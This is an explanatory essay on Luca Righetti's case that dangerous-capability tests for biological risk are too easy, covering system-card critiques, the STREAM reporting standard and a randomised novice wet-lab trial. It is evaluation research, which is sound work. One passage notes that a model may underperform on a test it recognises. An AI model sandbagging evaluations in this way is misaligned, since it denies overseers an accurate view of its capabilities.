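# Luca Righetti's argument that AI developers' dangerous capability tests should be harder

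## Why passing an easy test settles little

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run such tests before they release a model and report the results in a system card, which they publish with the model. Many of the tests concern biological weapons, because a chatbot could supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks.

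Luca Righetti's essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* appeared in August 2024 on Ajeya Cotra's blog *Planned Obsolescence*. Righetti argued that the tests then in use could rule out dangerous capabilities in a weak model but could not show that a strong model was dangerous, and that strong models might arrive soon.

Righetti worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He has also worked at the UK government's Office for AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he now leads a team on national security risks from AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to its profile *Luca Righetti*. He also collaborates with METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. In *Luca Righetti*, his mentor profile for the research training programme MATS, he describes that work as making system cards and tests more rigorous.

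### From a failed test to a safe model

The argument concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives almost no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. The people in question are usually novices, with little or no laboratory training in biology. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set one of these thresholds at about the same level, which is meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate science background.

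Developers cannot ask novices to build a weapon to check whether a model would help them, so they use a rule-out test, which is easier than the real harmful task. They reason that anyone who helps make a weapon needs at least the skill being tested. On this reasoning, a model that lacks the skill even when testers try hard to bring it out cannot help make a weapon, so the developer may release it. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, a case that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer, for *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that developers implicitly relied on this argument whenever they pointed to low scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models.

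The phrase "even when testers try hard" matters because elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance, can change a result completely. Righetti cites a family of cybersecurity tests for software flaws on which an older model had scored 2%. Google's Project Zero team reached 71% with a newer model and better tooling. A developer that had ruled out danger based on the first score would have had to reconsider.

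### The ladder of tests

Righetti asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of an AI company who has to judge a new model, and then describes tests that get harder one step at a time.

Exams like the Biology Olympiad measure recall of facts that anyone, including an attacker, could already find with a search engine. Yet when models scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants by 2024, some people took this to mean that AI could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly virus.

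A company can ask experts for "Google-proof" questions on the specialised biology that a weapon would require. The UK AI Safety Institute did this, and the best models did about as well as biology PhD students who spent an hour on each question with internet access. The result is impressive, but it may not convince a sceptic, because laboratory work takes more than facts. A scientist has to plan a procedure (a "protocol") in detail and adapt it to a particular room and set of equipment. The molecular biologist Erika DeBenedictis, whom Righetti quotes, compares this to cooking, where a recipe that worked in one kitchen may need several attempts in another.

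The third kind of test gives the model a protocol, describes what went wrong when somebody tried it, and asks the model to find the mistake. FutureHouse, a start-up that builds AI for science, had just run a test of this kind with funding from Open Philanthropy. Models scored well below PhD researchers. In August 2024, the inability argument therefore still held for this kind of test, but less firmly than the scores suggested, because the human experts could use tools and the models could not.

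Even if a later model passes, a novice troubleshooting with it may not know which questions to ask, though an expert would. The novice may also lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing or from a mentor. Somebody who has never held a pipette, to use Righetti's example, will measure small volumes badly and contaminate samples however good the advice is.

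The fourth test takes place in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. Novices attempt a set of biology challenges, some with an AI mentor and some with only the internet. OpenAI had announced plans for a similar test. Even a positive result would leave room for doubt. The challenges might be much easier than work on a dangerous pathogen, and few terrorists have a professional laboratory. An attacker must also obtain materials and plan the attack.

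Some of Righetti's readers found these last doubts too reassuring. One, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern in a biology laboratory, called the lack of hands-on skill "a very thin line of defense". Plenty of people have spent a month in a laboratory, and an attacker could recruit one of them or pay for lessons. The same reader argued that the cooking comparison offers little comfort if millions of people have cooked other things before and each can make several attempts. This is a fair objection to the fourth rung, because a test on complete beginners may miss the people who need the least help.

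Righetti's central claim is that a model that fails one of these tests is probably safe, but "if it succeeds, it's still not clear whether it's actually dangerous". Each time a model passes, companies make the next test somewhat harder, and a pass on that test is open to dispute too.

### What a result does to the odds

The following example uses invented numbers to show how an easy test is informative in only one direction. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, meaning it would give novices serious uplift, and that developers can choose between an easy test and a hard one.

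| Test (invented numbers) | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | about 0.3% | about 15% |
| Hard | 80% | 2% | about 2% | about 82% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. On the easy test, 99 of the dangerous models pass, but so do 540 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the models that pass are dangerous. Of the 361 models that fail, only one is dangerous. A fail is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is harmless than a pass is that it is dangerous. A chief executive whose estimate of the chance of danger rises from 10% to 15% has little more reason to delay a product than before.

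On the hard test, 80 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous to about 82%. A fail lowers it to about 2%, which is reassuring, though less so than a fail on the easy test. A pass on the hard test is as strong a sign of danger as a fail on the easy test is of harmlessness. Dangerous models are forty times as likely as harmless ones to pass the hard test (80% against 2%), and harmless models are forty times as likely as dangerous ones to fail the easy test (40% against 1%).

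If harmless models get better at biology questions until 99% of them also pass the easy test, a pass leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at 10%, where it started, and almost no model fails. The test is then saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them or rule anything out.

Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model is safe only if almost all dangerous models would pass it, as the 99% figure assumes. If poor elicitation made one in five dangerous models fail, a fail would lower the probability that a model is dangerous only to about 5%.

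### The forecast, and the benchmarks since

AI executives were saying that models could become extremely powerful within a couple of years. Righetti wrote that if they were right, then as soon as 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every dangerous capability test built by then, and many decision-makers might still find the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

Ten months later Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the published biological tests of eight developers. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they had run any. Among the rest, automatically graded benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had largely saturated two of the three most common benchmarks. One was a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and the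 other was LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that includes the troubleshooting questions. Ho and Berg also had doubts about the troubleshooting questions, because FutureHouse made them by planting errors in public protocols, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

The third was the Virology Capabilities Test, a difficult test of the tacit knowledge that virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, the expert baseline for the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared 27 models on eight benchmarks and also found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the test's questions without images. The best score on those questions rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025.

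Anthropic called the virology test saturated because its model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed because 43.8% is far from a perfect score. Each is right about a different use of the test. It could still rank models against one another, but it could no longer support the argument that a model knew less than a virologist and so could not help.

Ho and Berg interpreted the scores much as Righetti did. They wrote that poor scores are a good sign but that good scores are "highly ambiguous". They gave extra weight to the virology result because the test was difficult, but concluded that the tests overall were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons. The tests barely measured physical skill or access to equipment, the two bottlenecks that sceptics stress most. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics overrate the importance of physical skill, and noted that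 many people already have access to equipment. Their conclusion gives some support to the second half of the forecast, but it is not wholly independent, because Righetti commented on their draft. One developer, Anthropic, had already responded to ambiguous evidence by adding safeguards as a precaution.

Scores have kept rising, though more slowly on the virology test. In April 2026 SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind that test, tried it on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. The model scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. In June GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model also scored about 60% on a related molecular biology test and 68% on World-Class Bio, a set of questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. It beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks.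 SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, dated 2 December 2026, describes OpenAI's newest flagship as still highly capable, with mixed changes and no distinct step up.

For written tests, the first half of the forecast came true on schedule. That was the safer half to predict, since Righetti had cited a British test on which accuracy had already risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The evidence on harder tasks is less settled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) describes uplift as large and saturated for information, substantial but still growing for tacit knowledge and design, and low and uncertain across the full chain from idea to weapon. It identifies no single biological test that could be decisive.

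Developers have meanwhile kept making their tests gradually harder, much as Righetti described. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, still relies on SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, but adds tasks in which the model must design something. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out several kinds of test he had not seen before, including one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments and another in which it runs a simulated wet-lab workflow by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presents a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data. These tests are harder and closer to real work, but none of them has a novice carry out laboratory work.

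Failure has also become harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about high-concern human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they did answer. If refusals count as wrong answers, a very capable model looks weak. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that a model may underperform on a test it recognises. In either case, dangerous models would fail more often, so the inability argument loses some of the force that Righetti granted it.

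### Tests at several levels

Righetti proposed designing tests by working backwards from a "gold standard", a randomised controlled trial in which novices try to make a harmless virus, some with an AI mentor and some without. One reader replied that it would be more accurate to ask for tests at several levels, each matched to a different degree of danger. Righetti raises a similar issue in his footnotes, where he asks whether success by 5% of participants would be alarming enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%, but he doesn't answer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* also argues that dangerous biological ability will probably emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at a single clear threshold.

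The invented numbers also support testing at several levels of difficulty. A fail on the easy test gives more reassurance than a fail on the hard one, and costs far less to obtain. Of the thousand models, 361 would fail the easy test and could skip the expensive trial, though one of them would be dangerous. But this saves money only when models fail the easy test, and the leading models no longer fail the knowledge benchmarks of late 2026.

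In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) formally modelled where to put testing effort. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate at each point on it. Their estimate of an AI system's danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be lower than the true level. If the detection rate is a constant k and the system is a distance d past the danger threshold, the chance that every test misses the crossing is e^(−kd). With k at 0.5 and d at 5, that is about 8%.

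The next scenario illustrates Righetti's worry by reducing testing at higher levels. The scale runs to 10 and the threshold is at 5, but above 6 the detection rate drops to 0.1, as if evaluators had run out of resources for harder tests. By the top of the scale, the chance of having missed the crossing of the threshold is around 10% if testing at lower levels was strong and 40% if it was weaker. If the threshold is above the point where testing is reduced, the chance exceeds 80% in both cases.

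If evaluators put nearly all their effort into severe tests, they badly underestimate how far models have come until one has already passed the threshold, and they notice the crossing later than they otherwise would. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between severe tests and tests near the current frontier.

Their result is much more useful for deciding where to spend money than for interpreting a pass. To keep the problem tractable, they assume there are no false alarms, so a model always fails a test aimed above its true level of danger. Easy biology tests break that assumption. A quiz that 60% of harmless models pass often gives false alarms, and sceptics objected to each successively harder test on the grounds that a pass might be a false alarm.

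## Did OpenAI's tests show that o1-preview was safe?

In his second essay, Righetti examined the inability argument OpenAI had used when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. o1-preview was an early version of a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in several areas. It rated o1-preview medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, having rated GPT-4o low a month earlier.

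OpenAI rated a model medium risk if it gave meaningfully better assistance to people who were already experts in a relevant field, and high risk if it gave such assistance to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. It had committed not to release a high-risk model until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. A medium rating required no special measures, so the launch depended on whether o1-preview could help novices.

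OpenAI's *o1 System Card* contains a good deal of evidence about experts. When biologists compared answers to questions about making a biological threat, they judged o1-preview's more accurate than human experts' 72% of the time. Six experts who used the model for a week all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. OpenAI wrote that its models did not enable novices to create biological threats, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

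Righetti disputed the evidence for that last claim in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, published on Planned Obsolescence. A later paper that Righetti co-wrote dates the essay to 21 November 2024. But Righetti probably drafted it in October, because the essay's opening refers to the September launch as "last month".

### Two questions about each test

OpenAI was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory that would have tested the claim directly, but it released o1-preview before the study was finished. It used three multiple-choice tests as stand-ins. For each one, Righetti asked whether the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory, and whether the model clearly fails it.

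The tests support OpenAI's claim only if both answers are yes. The first question matters because a model can fail a very hard test and still be useful to a beginner. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous, and that half of the dangerous models and 95% of the harmless ones would fail a hard test. A fail then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 5.5%.

| Test | o1-preview's score | Comparison | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Clear fail? |
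|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 74.5%, or 81% for the final model | Experts about 79%, GPT-4o 57% | Plausibly | No |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge test | 69.1% | GPT-4o 66.7%, no expert baseline | Hard to judge without sample questions | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | Experts 60%, chance 20% | Doubtful | Below experts, but without their tools |

Righetti thought that a clear fail on ProtocolQA, the FutureHouse troubleshooting test, would have been solid evidence that o1-preview was safe, because picking from a list of answers is easier than most work at a laboratory bench. But the final model scored 81%, and FutureHouse had found that human experts with internet access scored about 79%, a difference of about two questions out of 108. OpenAI reported the 81% without the expert baseline, so readers of the system card could tell that o1-preview had beaten GPT-4o but not that it had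 caught up with specialists.

The second test came from Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise in dangerous pathogens. It covers tacit knowledge that people normally get by contacting the scientists who wrote a paper or by trying the protocol themselves. OpenAI described o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o as non-trivial, while Righetti thought 2.4 percentage points looked "pretty trivial". The larger problem was that OpenAI gave no expert baseline. Although 69% sounds mediocre, it might already be as good as an expert's score if the test had many flawed questions, as difficult multiple-choice tests often do. Righetti noted that only 43% of the virology questions in one popular benchmark were free of errors. An average could also hide a very high score on one pathogen and a low score on another.

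Cloning Scenarios was the only test on which o1-preview did clearly worse than experts. It asks about the results of multi-step experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA. Experts need special software and 10 minutes to an hour for each question, and still get only 60% right. FutureHouse built the test to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research. Making a weapon may require only easier DNA work than the test covers, and for some weapons it requires none. A model could therefore do badly on this test and still be a good laboratory tutor.

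The cloning result is also imprecise. Righetti noticed that four of the five models in OpenAI's chart had scored exactly 39.4% and wondered whether there was a measurement error. He gives the number of questions as 41, but OpenAI used 33, so a score of 39.4% means 13 correct answers. With so few questions, ties are less surprising. A rough 95% confidence interval for the score runs from about 25% to 56%. The whole interval is below the experts' average, but its lower end is barely above the score expected from guessing.

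Righetti described the lower scores in the table as those of a "near-final" model, but in OpenAI's charts they belong to a research version without the safety training added before launch. The near-final version with that training scored slightly lower than the research version on all three tests, at 73.1%, 66.7% and 36.4%. The correction does not help OpenAI much, because the version without safety training is the better guide to what a model can do. The model that OpenAI released did better than both versions on ProtocolQA. OpenAI published no final score for the other two tests.

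### What the testers did not try

OpenAI made some effort at elicitation by reporting the answer that the model gave most often in 32 attempts, which usually helps a model. But the experts who took Cloning Scenarios had DNA software and could break each problem into parts, whereas o1-preview lacked the software and had to answer in a single response. The experts also had internet access for ProtocolQA, and it is unclear whether the model did.

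Tools might not have changed the result. In a pilot study published a month after the system card, the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software. The software improved their performance on a different biology task but had no clear effect on the cloning test, where some models did slightly worse. Righetti reported this finding although it weakened the objection, and replied that testers can take months to find a set-up that works. OpenAI planned to let users connect its o1 models to outside tools, and had not said it would repeat the tests first.

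A more serious gap was that nobody tested novices using the model, which was the situation the rating was about. A person can ask follow-up questions, notice that an answer makes no sense and try again. Righetti pieced together results from several OpenAI documents on an earlier set of long-form biology questions. Novices had scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, although GPT-4o by itself apparently scored close to zero. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading between those documents, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it is roughly right, the score a model gets by itself can be a very poor guide to how much it helps novices.

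Developers can also allow for later improvements by forecasting them. Anthropic did this for Claude 3, estimating a 30% chance that within three months the model would cross a warning level that called for harder tests. OpenAI published no such forecast for o1-preview.

Righetti could not tell from the published tests whether o1-preview met the definition of high risk, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." The essay does not argue that the model was dangerous or that OpenAI should have rated it high risk.

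OpenAI could have answered that its claim never depended on these three tests, because novices lack hands-on skill that no written advice can supply, whatever a model scores. But then the tests would not be evidence for the claim, and OpenAI would have had no way to notice when the claim stopped being true. OpenAI also described the two FutureHouse tests as an early indicator of success with important laboratory tasks, so it should have explained why an expert-level score did not count against its conclusion.

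Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail to make his criticism possible, and noted that other companies published much less. This creates an awkward incentive to publish less, since a developer that had released no scores would have avoided this kind of criticism. Righetti also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. A funder has some interest in presenting its benchmarks as important, but the essay mostly explains why OpenAI should not have relied on these two as much as it did.

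### The reception, and OpenAI's next system card

The most substantial response came from BioLP-bench's author, who was less confident than Righetti in this kind of test. BioLP-bench also has models look for mistakes in laboratory protocols, and Righetti had cited it as further evidence because o1-preview scored 36% on it and experts about 38%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on ProtocolQA, at 48% and 53%, while on BioLP-bench Claude scored only 7% and GPT-4o 17%. Nobody knew why tests that supposedly measured the same skill produced different results.

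Righetti replied that the results looked more consistent when compared with the expert baselines. Experts and o1-preview both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, so BioLP-bench might be twice as hard. Righetti wrote that it would be more worrying if o1-preview matched experts on only one of the tests. BioLP-bench's creator accepted this for o1-preview but doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable, because BioLP-bench's baseline used graduate students to save money, while FutureHouse's used PhD-level scientists.

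Righetti's reply works for o1-preview but does not explain the difference between Claude and GPT-4o. Extra difficulty should lower both models' scores, but one fell much further than the other. This matters for the first of Righetti's two questions, because it is hard to say whether a test is easier than helping a novice if nobody is sure what the test measures.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the essay. In 2025, another reader wrote that the two questions still seemed useful for assessing that year's system cards.

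On 5 December 2024, two weeks after the essay's publication, OpenAI released a system card for the full o1 model with a different set of biology tests. OpenAI (2024) turned ProtocolQA into a test with written answers, which it called harder and more realistic, and gave it to 19 PhD scientists as an expert baseline. It added BioLP-bench, virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, and 50 open-ended questions based on the work experience of virologists and molecular biologists. It also published an expert baseline for the Gryphon test and no longer included Cloning Scenarios. These changes answer several of Righetti's complaints, but the essay probably did not cause them, since OpenAI would have needed more than two weeks to recruit and test 19 scientists.

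In the new baselines, the median expert scored 57% on the Gryphon test, and every model OpenAI tested had beaten that, including GPT-4o. Righetti suspected that 69% might be an expert's score, and he was right if the comparison is with a typical expert. But no model beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The median seems the better comparison for this purpose, because a novice would gain a lot from being able to consult even a typical specialist at any hour.

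The results on the written version of ProtocolQA were better for OpenAI. All the models scored below both the experts' consensus of 57% and their median of 42%, so o1-preview no longer matched experts once the format changed. On BioLP-bench, which has a similar format, o1-preview scored 36% against an expert average of 38.4%, which is hardly a clear fail. The model thus roughly matched experts on one troubleshooting test and fell short on another, a pattern Righetti had said would look inconsistent. This may be because the two tests used different groups of experts.

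The written version is harder, so a poor score on it is less reassuring than a poor score on the multiple-choice version. OpenAI again rated the model medium risk and repeated its sentence about hands-on skills word for word. It also warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on risk, partly because people who used a model for weeks or months might get more out of it than the tests measured.

METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the rewritten ProtocolQA. METR was advising OpenAI on tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and concluded that ProtocolQA seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model high. METR therefore made several recommendations about that test. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations overall. Doubts at Epoch AI about ProtocolQA's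 planted errors are a reason to be uneasy about depending on it.

### A standard for reporting tests

Righetti spent much of his essay looking for information that OpenAI had left out, such as an expert baseline or the final model's score. In August 2025 he and seven co-authors proposed a standard that would make this search unnecessary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They drew heavily on a checklist that Righetti had developed for the essay, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

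The criteria fall into six categories:

- how the test relates to a threat
- how its makers built and graded it
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the human or other baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results

This scheme covers both of Righetti's questions. A developer has to state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and ideally whether it chose them before running the test. It must also give a human baseline or explain why there is none. In one sample answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers to copy, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it and calls for more testing.

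Under other criteria, which go beyond the essay, developers should say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how much better the model might become within three to six months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

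All of this information must appear in the report. A developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, which is where Righetti found the 79% for ProtocolQA. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, and no real report has come close.

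STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A company could meet every criterion even if its tests were bad and it drew the wrong conclusion from them, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe. If the o1-preview card had followed the standard, a reader could have answered Righetti's second question quickly, but answering the first would still have required judgement about what novices need.

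In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. They counted 23 criteria for this comparison, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. Sixteen of the 23 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report met the other seven.

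Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so any single test meets fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the three companies printed an example question, fully described its elicitation or specified what results would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission matters most for the inability argument, because a developer that hasn't specified those results can find a reason to dismiss each test after the model has passed it.

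Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert baselines from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison is uneven, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

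OpenAI had reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, which suggested no progress. It had asked the models to choose one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's report, requires models to identify every correct answer. On that version o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

All three graders had also written the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable observers might disagree with some of their grades. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the results describe what companies did unprompted. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had become more detailed over time, and that each company could easily improve by copying what the others already did well. It is not clear that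 any developer has since adopted the standard.

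## The harder test: a randomised trial in a laboratory

In Righetti's gold-standard trial, half of a large group of non-experts would have an AI mentor and the other half would have only the internet. Each person would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab, and about three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Participants would have to find and adapt a protocol, buy their own equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks and learn the practical skills without a teacher. Anyone who made the virus would win a large prize. Righetti expected this trial to cost far more than any test that companies had announced, but he could imagine experts and decision-makers agreeing that a model that passed posed a massive risk.

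Righetti allowed for changes to make the trial safer. The organisers could pick a virus they knew would be defective and would at worst cause mild, treatable symptoms. An expert could watch and step in before anything harmful happened, and a trusted team working with law enforcement could take over the most dangerous steps. If the trial was still impractical or unethical, he wanted people to agree in advance on another test hard enough for its results to justify action.

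One reader asked what would follow if both groups did well. Righetti replied that this would be bad, but that AI would not be making the difference, so adding safeguards to models would probably be the wrong way to reduce the risk. That seems right for the virus in question. But if most people can finish a task with a search engine, the AI group has little room to do better, and the organisers would need a harder task to find out how much AI helps.

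Researchers at SecureBio have since agreed with the reader who called missing bench skills a weak defence. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) sort tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire, estimating that people learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that these are common, since American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

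### Eight weeks with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a randomised controlled trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, and Righetti is one of its two senior authors. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. After a four-hour course on using chatbots, 77 people were randomly assigned to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous biology questions.

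Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks. The first was accurate pipetting. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The fifth was measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols, had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could make as many attempts as they liked.

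The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Two couriers with no part in the design or analysis collected the samples and mixed the groups together. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the passing mark for virus production after the trial, but they were still blind to the groups, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

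| | Righetti's proposal | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One virus, start to finish | Five separate tasks, some of them simplified |
| Laboratory | Secure, but like a garage | Fully equipped and professional |
| Materials | Participants buy them | Organisers supply them |
| Time | About three months | Eight weeks, or 156 hours |
| Reward | Large prize for success | Hourly pay and a completion bonus |

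Supplying the laboratory and materials made the work easier for every participant. It also removed planning and purchasing, so the trial did not test whether AI helps with those. Other rules made the work harder. Participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, as a group of real attackers could. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who can complete the separate tasks may not be able to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

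### Four completions against five

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, which divides the first rate by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters, but also with AI more than doubling it.

The rates for each task, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, look somewhat better for AI:

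| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture. Among all participants, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Dropouts probably do not explain this, because the two groups lost almost the same number of people. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one result at this significance level could easily be luck.

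In the internet group, 55% of the near-beginners succeeded at cell culture with no mentor and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This gives some support to Jia and colleagues' claim about basic skills, though the low success rates on DNA assembly and virus production suggest that other parts of the work are much harder to learn.

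Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, so that data from tasks with many successes could inform the estimates for those with few. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had registered.

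They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, all except the completion of DNA assembly. Those leads amount to far fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence, because nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the fourth, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead for several steps. A model that takes the order of the steps into account gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further, depending on the task. AI most plausibly helped novices to get started and make progress, but there is little sign that it helped them to finish.

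### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The AI group had four completions and the other group had five, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. If AI really doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, they would have found a significant result about one time in three. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, they would still have missed the effect roughly one time in four.

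So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. How much that matters depends on what people believed beforehand. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters, who have a track record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At that rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed them, instead of four.

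Virologists made the largest errors, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it, while superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between these groups are noisy. The virologists were far too optimistic about novices, but their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may therefore have overestimated beginners but judged fairly well how much a chatbot would help, though the ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual thought. Once they knew the results, forecasters expected the AI group's completion rate to be 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

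### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

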